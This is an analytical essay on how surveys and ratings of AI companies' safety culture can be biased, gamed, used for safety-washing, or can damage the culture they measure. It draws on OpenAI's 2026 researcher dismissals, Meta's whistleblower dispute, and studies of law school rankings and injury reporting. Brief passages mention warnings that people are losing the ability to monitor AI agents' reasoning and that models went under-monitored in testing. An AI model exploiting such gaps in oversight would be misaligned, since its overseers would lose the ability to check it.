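The best-known figures on the size of the effect come from recruitment. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and his colleagues pooled 33 studies that compared the personality test scores of job applicants and non-applicants. Applicants scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but only about a tenth higher on extraversion and openness. They seem to have raised their scores most on the traits that employers obviously want.

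A shift of that size would matter a great deal in a staff survey. Suppose employees' opinions of a company follow a bell curve, and the 60% with the best opinions tick "agree". If everyone's answers moved up by 0.45 standard deviations, about 76% would agree, enough to clear the 70% mark in the AI Safety Index. With a shift of 0.11, only 64% would agree.

The larger figure should not be applied directly to employee surveys. Conscientious people may apply for different jobs from other people, so part of the gap could be a real difference between the groups. Applicants also give their names and want the job, whereas employees answer questions about their company, usually without giving their names. The recruitment studies provide evidence that stakes change answers, to some questions much more than others, but weaker evidence of how many points an AI company would gain.

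### Fear of being identified

Many surveys that companies describe as anonymous are only confidential, meaning that a consultancy knows who gave each answer and promises not to tell. Even when names are removed, answers can sometimes be traced to a person. If a survey of 1,000 people asks for their team (ten options), length of service (four) and office (three), there are 120 possible combinations. The average combination contains about eight people, and some will contain only one.

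Consultancies often withhold results for very small groups, but a manager may be able to work them out by subtraction. If a report shows that 30 of the 40 people in a department feel safe raising concerns, and that 30 of the 36 people in its largest team do, then the other four, whose group was too small to report, must all have said that they don't feel safe.

Few employees will do this arithmetic, but they may reasonably suspect that somebody could. That suspicion is most justified in small specialist teams, where the people best placed to judge an AI company's safety practices often work.

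### Shares, mission and loyalty

Even employees who fully trust the survey may want their company to score well. *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, a Croatian article in Lider on resignations at OpenAI in 2024, pointed out that shares in such a start-up can be worth more to staff than their salaries. If investors come to care about culture scores, a bad result could reduce the value of the shares held by the employees who answered the survey.

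Protecting the share price is probably a weak reason to lie on its own, because one answer changes the score so little. Suppose an employee holds $2 million in shares at a company of 1,000 people, and a ten-point drop in the culture score would cut the share price by 1%. The full drop would cost her $20,000, but her honest answer lowers the score by only 0.1 points, which costs her $200. If she also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will trace the answer to her and that she will lose $1 million in future share awards, her expected loss from being identified is $1,000. On these invented numbers, that is five times the loss on her shares.

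People defend their colleagues or company out of loyalty, without asking how much difference one answer makes. Someone who joined a developer because she wanted AI to go well also has a reason to believe that the company is careful, since otherwise she might have to conclude that she is doing harm. Her favourable answers would then reflect self-deception, which a more secure questionnaire would not prevent.

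### Marking a company down to force change

Some employees might rate their company's safety culture lower than they think it deserves. If a low score would bring in a regulator or embarrass the chief executive, employees who want the company to change have a reason to exaggerate its faults.

British students have used a survey as leverage in a similar way. In 2017 the National Union of Students called for a boycott of the National Student Survey because the government planned to use the results in ratings that would affect how much universities could charge. At about a dozen universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, too few students replied for the results to be published. The parallel is only partial, since the students withheld answers instead of giving false ones, but they were objecting to how officials meant to use the survey, not to its questions.

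AI companies employ many people who want the industry to change course. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If 9% of a company's staff switched from favourable to unfavourable answers as a tactic, a score of 72% would fall to 63%.

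That is close to an upper limit, because many of the signatories would probably have given low marks sincerely. They also signed their petition publicly, and nothing suggests that any of them would falsify a survey. The possibility of falsified answers may do more harm by giving managers an excuse. A manager who receives a bad result can blame activists, and an outsider who has only the totals cannot show that he is wrong.

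### When the unhappy don't reply

A survey can mislead even if every answer is honest. A developer might have 1,000 staff, of whom 600 view its safety culture favourably and 400 do not. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second reply, the survey collects 480 favourable answers and 160 unfavourable ones. The company would then report that 75% of 640 respondents view its culture favourably, although only 60% of all staff do.

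The published odds of a favourable answer equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. Here the true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and favourable staff are twice as likely to reply, so the published odds are 3 to 1. To lift the same company from 60% to the 70% mark, favourable staff would need to be only about 1.56 times as likely to reply, for instance with response rates of 80% and 51%.

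Even with a response rate of 64%, nobody knows what the 360 people who did not reply think. The true figure could be anywhere from 48%, if they all had unfavourable views, to 84%, if they all had favourable ones. Only a higher response rate, or other evidence about the people who did not reply, can narrow that range. A statistician who treated the 640 respondents as a random sample would give the 75% a margin of error of about two points, which would not account for this uncertainty.

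Non-response and cautious answers can also together inflate a score. If a quarter of the 160 critics who replied had ticked the favourable answer out of caution, the company would have reported 81%.

The bias can also run the other way, because angry people are sometimes the most eager to reply. If the response rates were reversed, the same company would report 43%. The direction of the bias probably depends on whether critics expect replying to get them in trouble or to lead to changes.

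Employees who expect nothing to change may not bother to answer a survey, even if they are not afraid to. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty US House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. Citing the New York Times, the letter says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, employees who heard about the exchange had reason to think that a survey would be a waste of time.

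### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2026 dismissals

In 2024, Lider reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, confirmed publicly that he had given up a huge sum to leave without signing. Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said the company was changing it.

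These terms covered departing employees, so they did not stop anyone from answering a staff survey honestly. They would have been a bigger obstacle to an assessor who wanted to interview former employees, who might otherwise be the most candid because they no longer have a job to lose.

The dismissals of 2026 are more relevant to current staff. In September at least some of OpenAI's researchers felt free to criticise the company under their own names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post in which Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

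The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. On 1 October the company alleged a pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information but did not say what the information was, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

Two of the three said that OpenAI had blamed their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had actually dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor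 what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the dismissals "pretextual", as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

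OpenAI denies that it retaliated against the three researchers. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express published in full, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described and said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

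OpenAI's investigation methods may affect candour as much as the dismissals. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Companies have to investigate leaks, and this one concerned model designs that OpenAI guards closely. But an employee who knows that her employer has inspected colleagues' private phones may be less likely to trust its promise not to look at who said what in a survey.

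Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as writing that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said staff could disagree openly before then. Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns and to talk to third parties. This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, and it does not show how many colleagues feel that way. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented on the dismissals at all, which could reflect fear, loyalty or a polite reluctance to discuss former colleagues in public.

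What staff believe about the dismissals will affect their survey answers more than who is right. If OpenAI had good grounds but keeps them private, as employers often must, its staff still can't tell which conversations are safe. A culture survey run by an outside organisation would ask them to tell a third party what is wrong with their employer, which is close to the reason Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave for their dismissal. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever side is right.

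A rise in fear could even raise a culture score, by making employees who feel unsafe less likely to reply. Suppose that 60% of a company's staff feel safe raising concerns and that everyone is equally likely to reply, so the survey reports 60%. A dismissal then reduces the share who feel safe to 50%. If those who don't feel safe are now half as likely as the others to reply, the next survey will report 67%, a rise of seven points, even though the true share has fallen by ten.

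### Randomised response and list experiments

Survey researchers have methods that let people admit something without revealing it. In randomised response, chance supplies some of the answers, so that no single answer proves anything. One version works as follows:

1. The survey asks: "In the past year, have you kept quiet about a safety concern because you feared the consequences?"
2. Each employee rolls a die in private.
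3. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers yes, and anyone who rolls a 6 answers no, whatever the truth is.
4. Everyone else answers truthfully.
5. The researcher subtracts the answers that the die should have produced.

If a share π of staff have kept quiet, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π. If 300 of 1,000 people answer yes, the researcher subtracts 1/6 from 0.30, divides by 4/6, and estimates that 20% of staff have kept quiet.

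An employee who answers yes can always say that she rolled a 1, but this protects her only partly. If 20% of staff have kept quiet, a yes should raise a manager's estimate of the chance that she has from 20% to about 56%. Forcing more answers would protect her better but make the results less precise.

The method also fails if people do not trust it. A nervous employee who rolls a 1 may refuse to write "yes" when it isn't true. If everyone who rolled a 1 wrote "no", only about 13% would answer yes, and the formula would put the share of staff who had kept quiet at minus 5%. A researcher who saw that impossible figure would know something had gone wrong, but milder cheating would produce a believable estimate that was too low.

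In a list experiment, the researcher divides staff into two groups at random and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend" and "I have changed teams this year". The other group gets the same four and a fifth, "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.2 suggests that 20% of staff have kept quiet.

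The researcher should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person, because someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive one is true of her. The method also assumes that the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others.

Both methods sacrifice precision. If every employee answers a direct question honestly, the count is exact. The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error that the two methods would add, assuming that everyone takes part and follows the instructions, and that the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1 in a list experiment:

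| Number of staff | Randomised response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.5 points | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±8 points | ±28 points |
| 50 | ±16 points | ±55 points |

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Suppose that 20% have kept quiet about a concern but half of them would deny it, so a direct question gives 10%. With 1,000 staff, randomised response would typically miss the true figure by about 2 percentage points and a list experiment by about 6, compared with about 10 for the direct question. In a safety team of 50, randomised response would typically miss by about 8 points, only slightly better than the direct question, and a list experiment by about 28. A developer could combine several years of answers from a small team, but only if the team's culture stayed the same over that period.

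Neither method gets answers from people who throw the questionnaire away or corrects answers that are sincere but wrong. They also do little about employees who want to protect the company, because a "no" given under randomisation improves its score as much as a "no" to an ordinary question.

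## Safety-washing: using a score to look safer than the company is

Safety-washing means leading outsiders to believe that a company or product is safer than it is. It differs from gaming, which changes the score itself, because a company can safety-wash with an accurate score. For example, a developer games its survey if it coaches staff until 75% say they feel safe raising concerns. If 75% say so without coaching, the survey is sound, but the developer is safety-washing if it cites the result to advertise its models as the safest on the market. A company can also do both by inflating a score and then exaggerating what it means.

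### From hotel towels to AI companies

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in the 1980s, after noticing that hotels asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and concluding that they mostly wanted smaller laundry bills. By 2023, people worried about AI risk were using "safety-washing" in a similar way. One example was a company that sets up a safety team and shows it off to journalists but gives it little power.

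Researchers have since broadened the meaning of "safety-washing". In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues applied it to safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safely AI models behave. They found that scores on many of these tests rose with models' general abilities, so a developer could pass off an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, uses the term for the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluation methods. A badly designed test can cause this even if nobody makes a misleading claim. The original meaning is the useful one for culture scores because it concerns what companies lead people to believe.

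The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, while experts disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. A critic who thinks a company has chosen the wrong research could dismiss all its safety claims as safety-washing, and the word would then express little more than disagreement. A fairer test is to compare a company's conduct with its own statements.

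### What a critic has to show

Before accusing a company of safety-washing, a critic should be able to point to:

1. **A claim.** The company said or implied something about its safety, for instance by quoting a score.
2. **A gap.** The facts fall short of that claim.
3. **An audience.** Customers, investors, officials or others are likely to believe the claim and act on it.

The US Federal Trade Commission has a similar test for deceptive advertising. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and the commission does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive them.

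The definition of safety-washing shouldn't require intent to deceive either. A hospital that buys an unsafe model because of a false claim is no better off if the seller believed the claim. Outsiders can rarely prove what managers were thinking, and excusing every sincere mistake would reward managers for not checking. But many readers will take the word as an accusation of lying, so a critic who has no evidence of lying should tell them that.

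### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI developer runs a sound survey in which 82% of its 900 staff say they can raise concerns without fear. It then tells hospitals that its models have an "82% safety rating". This is safety-washing, because the hospitals will think somebody has tested the models when nobody has. If the company had instead published the question, the response rate and the result, the 82% would have misled hardly anyone.

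Another developer promises to investigate every safety concern within 30 days. A rating organisation gives the policy 9 out of 10, and the company quotes this score to investors. Staff raised 40 concerns last year, and managers investigated 12. The rating is accurate, since it covers only the policy's text, but investors will assume the company follows its policy. If managers had investigated 38 of the 40, they would still have broken their promise twice, but it would be unfair to accuse the company of safety-washing because the investors' impression would be roughly right.

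The chief executive of a third company tells a regulator that any engineer can stop a launch. She believes it, and the company's rules give engineers that authority. No engineer has ever tried, and most of them tell an interviewer that they wouldn't dare. Her claim meets all the conditions for safety-washing, although she has not lied. A better test of her honesty is whether she keeps making the claim after reading the interviews, because she would then be deceiving the regulator.

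### Meta and *Careless People*

In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, only a point behind Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable, but thought Meta had undercut them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and stifling dissent in other ways. Meta keeps its main whistleblower policy private, so the score depends partly on Meta's answers to the Institute's survey, where Meta called the policy "comprehensive".

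The agreement is with Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy from 2011 until the company, now called Meta, dismissed her in 2017. According to CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*, she was to receive $780,000 and promised not to make disparaging or critical statements about the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of cruel behaviour and describes efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, at Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book temporarily because Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". In May 2026 she sat silently through a panel at the Hay literary festival.

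Wynn-Williams sued Meta in June 2026, asking a federal court to lift the order and cancel the agreement, which she says she signed under duress. According to Ortutay's *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (2026), she alleges that Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach and has sent people to photograph her at public events. She also alleges that Meta had publicly promised to stop making employees sign clauses that bar them from discussing unlawful conduct at work.

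Meta replied that she had accepted a large severance payment, that an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke the agreement, and that the book is "riddled with false claims". It sees the suit as an attempt to avoid the arbitration she agreed to. CzechCrunch reported that a fuller arbitration hearing was due in October 2026.

Meta did claim that its policy was comprehensive, but it is less clear that its conduct contradicts that claim. Wynn-Williams had a contract with Meta and wrote a memoir about executives eight years after leaving. Her case doesn't show how Meta would treat a current researcher who reported a dangerous model through the proper channels.

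But a researcher considering going public couldn't rule out similar treatment. The Institute looked for an explicit statement that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and gave Meta 0 out of 10 on that item. Full marks on this item, one of 29, would have raised Meta's policy score only from 4.7 to about 5.0.

The Index's reviewers knew about the dispute, so they were not misled, and Meta received a D+ for governance. An investor who saw only the policy score might be misled. The case is good evidence that a policy score is a poor measure of how a company treats its critics, but weak evidence that Meta has safety-washed its AI work.

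### Other gaps between words and conduct

The clearest false claim in the Index's evidence concerns xAI's legal status. In 2023 xAI became a benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to public benefit as well as profit. It gave up that status in May 2024, but from November 2024 it described itself in court as still having it, and did so again in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute does not report whether xAI's lawyers knew the description was out of date. It might have misled a judge about xAI's priorities, though a company's legal form is weak evidence of its safety culture.

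Alibaba's code of ethics promises not to retaliate against employees who report violations. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after complaining internally without result. The company dismissed the manager, and its chief executive called the affair "shameful". Three months later it also dismissed the employee, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. If she told the truth, which is disputed, Alibaba broke its promise, though the case concerns workplace misconduct rather than AI.

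The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. A company that openly withdraws a pledge has stopped making the claim, so the withdrawal isn't safety-washing, but continuing to quote a rating it earned with the old pledge would be.

The Index mentions "safety-washing" in connection with model testing. It criticizes companies for presenting their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Such a claim may be literally true and still mislead customers about how much safer the product is.

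### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

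OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of them scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

A zero in the study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. A developer could guard its weights well and still score zero because it didn't disclose how, perhaps for security reasons. The average score therefore doesn't show that companies broke nearly half their promises.

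A point also doesn't prove that a company kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the child protection point for working with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either.

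Some of the companies' own progress reports come closer to safety-washing. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies, but pointed to material it had published for everyone. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the rewards covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave neither company the point. But they thought the commitments were too vague, so Meta and Salesforce may have sincerely believed they had done enough.

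OpenAI could easily oversell its score of 83%. One of the five indicators it missed was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which requires documents showing that such a team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This is probably the closest of the 30 indicators to safety culture, and only Google and Inflection met it. Although the score is accurate, OpenAI's first place would not prove that it has a good safety culture.

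### Choosing the most flattering rating

A company with several ratings can quote whichever looks best. Investors already face this problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, much lower than the correlation between credit ratings from different agencies.

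Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement between rating agencies to measurement, meaning that agencies used different evidence for the same topic. For example, one might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in the topics covered accounted for 38%, and differences in weighting for 6%. Two raters of safety culture could agree that whistleblowing matters but reach opposite conclusions about a company if one read its policies and the other counted tribunal cases.

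A company with six ratings can choose to advertise only its best one. As a rough estimate, if the raters' scores follow a bell curve and each pair of raters has a correlation of 0.54, an average company's best rating would typically be about 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of roughly 80% of other companies on that rater's list. The other five ratings are public, but few people who read the advertisement will look them up.

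Ratings of AI companies disagree less about how the companies rank, at least in the few cases where they cover the same companies. Wang and colleagues and the AI Safety Index both scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) and Meta, and their rankings differ only in whether OpenAI or Anthropic places higher. Part of this agreement may arise because raters rely heavily on the same company documents.

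But companies can still choose which scale to quote. Anthropic could quote 80% from Wang and colleagues, a C+ from the Index, or 34% from SaferAI's evaluation of safety frameworks. It came first or second each time, but 80% sounds excellent and 34% sounds like a failing grade.

A company can also quote only a favorable part of its rating. Meta scored 10 out of 10 for training staff about whistleblowing, and none of the other eight companies in the Index scored any points for it. Meta could truthfully advertise that top score even though the Index gave it a D+ overall, but it is not known to have done so.

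### Holding companies to their claims

Public claims can also do good, because other people can hold a company to them. The Index's reviewers argued that doing so is essential, and they most wanted companies reminded of their promises to pause. Journalists can do some of the reminding. A year after seven companies signed the first White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. Similarly, critics of OpenAI's pilots with outside assessors cited Sam Altman's earlier promise of access.

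Courts can go further, because they can examine internal documents and hear from staff. The best recent example is a social media case in which a group of US states sued Meta, alleging that it designed its products to addict children and misled the public about their safety. Meta called the claims unsubstantiated. It also tried to stop a whistleblower, Arturo Béjar, from testifying, because he had let his Signal chats with other insiders delete themselves. The judge refused, calling the attempt a "Hail Mary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta’s attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026).

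The judge later approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement does not establish that Meta's statements were false, but it is a warning to any company that makes safety claims, including AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI also relies partly on the company's public statements.

This kind of accountability depends on whether people who know the facts are free to speak. Agreements like the one Wynn-Williams signed silence former staff, and private arbitration keeps the dispute out of open court.

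The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be vague. American courts often dismiss phrases such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. A company that publishes its exact survey question, response rate and result takes a greater legal risk, because others can check those details.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that governments ask for precise commitments, specify what evidence would show that they had been met, and have companies report publicly on their progress, for instance after six months. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. The page makes false claims easier to spot, though it does not prove that Anthropic has kept its promises.

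## Whether measuring a culture can make it worse

Measuring a company's culture can damage it, for instance when executives respond to a poor survey result by tracking down the critics. The next survey could then accurately measure a culture that the first one had helped to damage. Gaming and safety-washing also mislead outsiders, but they can leave the culture much as it was.

Reactivity is change in people or organisations caused by measuring them. The change can be good, as most publishers of scores hope, or bad. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from law schools, factories, hospitals and a railway.

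### Law school rankings

The best-known study of reactivity concerns American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks every year. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder drew on interviews with more than a hundred administrators and professors. They attributed the rankings' effects to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

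A ranking is a self-fulfilling prophecy if it helps create the differences it shows. Part of a law school's rank came from a survey in which academics and lawyers rated law schools' reputations. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so they could fall back on the previous year's ranking. Strong applicants also preferred highly ranked schools, and their test scores helped keep those schools near the top. In this way, a small gap between two schools, perhaps due to chance, could become a real one.

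Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. It lets applicants compare a law school that trains students to serve poor rural clients with one that trains them for large firms, but it gives schools less reason to be good at anything the scale leaves out.

Espeland and Sauder found that some law schools had moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some spent heavily on brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey, and careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to count as employed. The scholarships are the clearest example of a change in the institution itself, because different students got the money. AAUP's *How law school rankings change legal education*, a review of Espeland and Sauder's later book, called the picture they paint fairly grim.

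Much of this evidence is administrators' own explanations of what they did. U.S. News ranked nearly every accredited school, so there was no comparable group of unranked schools, and some of the changes might have happened without the rankings.

A low culture score could plausibly be self-fulfilling for AI companies too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, points out that leading AI experts can choose their employer, and do move based on how serious they think a company is about safety. If a low score persuades careful engineers to work elsewhere, the company's culture will get worse even if the score was originally wrong.

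### Effort moves to the work that counts

A culture can also get worse because managers have limited time and, as the research on washback suggests, may neglect subjects that a survey leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when an employer should expect this and what to do about it.

In their model, an employee divides her effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. Her pay is β + αx, where β is a fixed sum, x is the measured result and α is the reward for each unit of it. She doesn't dislike all work, so she will work a certain number of hours for the fixed sum alone. If α is zero, she doesn't mind how she divides those hours, so she will divide them as her employer wishes. If α is even slightly above zero, and an hour on one task tires her as much as an hour on another, she will spend all her time on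 the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous or pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the owner does best to offer no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind the risk of losing it.

Most safety managers care about more than their bonus, so a less extreme example is more realistic. Suppose a manager at an AI developer has 40 hours a month for safety culture. She spends x hours on meetings where staff can raise worries and y hours checking whether engineers have fixed the faults that staff reported. The company's survey covers only the meetings. Each task is useless without the other, so let the benefit to safety be xy/10. If she values that benefit as much as the company does, and also gains b for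 each hour of meetings because they raise the score, her best choice is x = 20 + 5b, up to 40 hours.

| Reward per hour of meetings (b) | Hours of meetings | Hours checking repairs | Benefit to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In this table, whose numbers are invented, a small reward does little harm and a large one does a great deal. The survey score would rise with each row. In the inflation model, the score could rise while the culture stayed the same, but here the manager reduces the benefit to safety by doing more of something useful.

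The result depends on the two tasks competing for the manager's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task is more worthwhile if doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. Listening to her engineers for an hour, for example, may make it easier for her to check their repairs. They also recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A company could pay one person partly by the success of the meetings and give the person who checks repairs a fixed salary. But every manager has to react to bad news, so a company can't assign that task to a specialist.

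This is a theory, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect evidence for it. For example, electronics firms that found it hard to measure individual sales were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents on commission. The English eye hospital is a closer parallel to a safety score. It met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and patients lost their sight.

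### Safety clutter

Managers may add training, forms and meetings to show that they are acting on a score. In 2018, Drew Rae and three fellow workplace safety researchers used the name "safety clutter" for safety work that builds up and persists without making operational work safer. *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk published by the Australian state regulator WorkSafe Queensland, uses the same definition and urges managers to find out how their safety procedures work in practice.

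Rae and his colleagues distinguished several kinds of clutter. Duplication means doing the same job twice, such as recording one hazard on two forms. Generalisation means applying a rule where it serves no purpose, such as making office staff complete a checklist written for a building site. Over-specification means prescribing more detail than the work needs.

Safety clutter tends to grow because adding a task is easier than removing one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from the safety software company myosh, quotes the finding that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. A manager who abolishes a form, by contrast, presumably risks looking careless if an accident follows. A published score could make this worse. If an index gives credit for annual training, a company has a reason to keep the training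 even after its staff have stopped learning from it.

People can disagree about what counts as clutter. Rae said on The Safety of Work podcast that if two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. But Kroll and colleagues note that organisations that run dangerous technology reliably often let responsibilities overlap on purpose, so that people can check each other's work. A second engineer who tests a model separately may find faults the first one missed, but her signature on the first one's report is clutter if signing is all she does.

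AI companies already produce a lot of safety documentation, such as descriptions of their models and training data. Kroll and colleagues think such documents can help people notice and discuss risks, but can equally become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". They add that little research has examined which happens. Experience in other industries makes it reasonable to guess that culture scores would create a lot of useless paperwork for AI developers, but this has not been established.

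### Bad news that costs points

If a score falls whenever someone reports a problem, managers may discourage reports and staff may stop making them. The figures then become less accurate, and the company loses information it needs to prevent accidents. Suppose engineers report 40 near misses a year and a quarter of the reports lead to a repair. If a bonus for low numbers cuts the reports to 16, the figure looks 60% better, but the company makes four repairs instead of ten.

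In 1999, Glenn Pransky and colleagues studied injury reporting at three American industrial sites whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of them. Workers said they did not report problems because they feared reprisals, thought pain was a normal part of work, did not want to lose their usual job, or had seen managers ignore earlier reports. The researchers concluded that the companies' safety incentives had indirectly discouraged proper reporting.

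Not every ache is an injury that a worker should report, which may explain some of the large gap between symptoms and reports. Pransky and his colleagues also had no similar sites without incentives for comparison, so they couldn't tell how many injuries would have gone unreported anyway. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the research and found only two studies of whether safety incentive schemes affect reporting. Neither found a link, although several experts told the office that rewarding low injury rates discourages reports.

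Managers can suppress bad news without silencing anyone. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, and the bank's sale of bonds at a loss set off the run that destroyed it. An AI developer that disliked the result of its culture survey could similarly decide that the questions were at fault. Outsiders would find that decision hard to criticise, because sometimes it would be correct.

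Counts of reported concerns are most open to this kind of harm. A survey question about whether staff feel able to report is probably safer, because it does not directly penalise reports. But managers who lose a bonus over the answers still have a reason to resent the staff who gave them.

### When staff speak up and nothing follows

When management surveys employees, it signals that it wants to know what is wrong. If employees answer honestly and management does nothing, they may conclude that speaking up is pointless, then say less in later surveys and report fewer actual faults.

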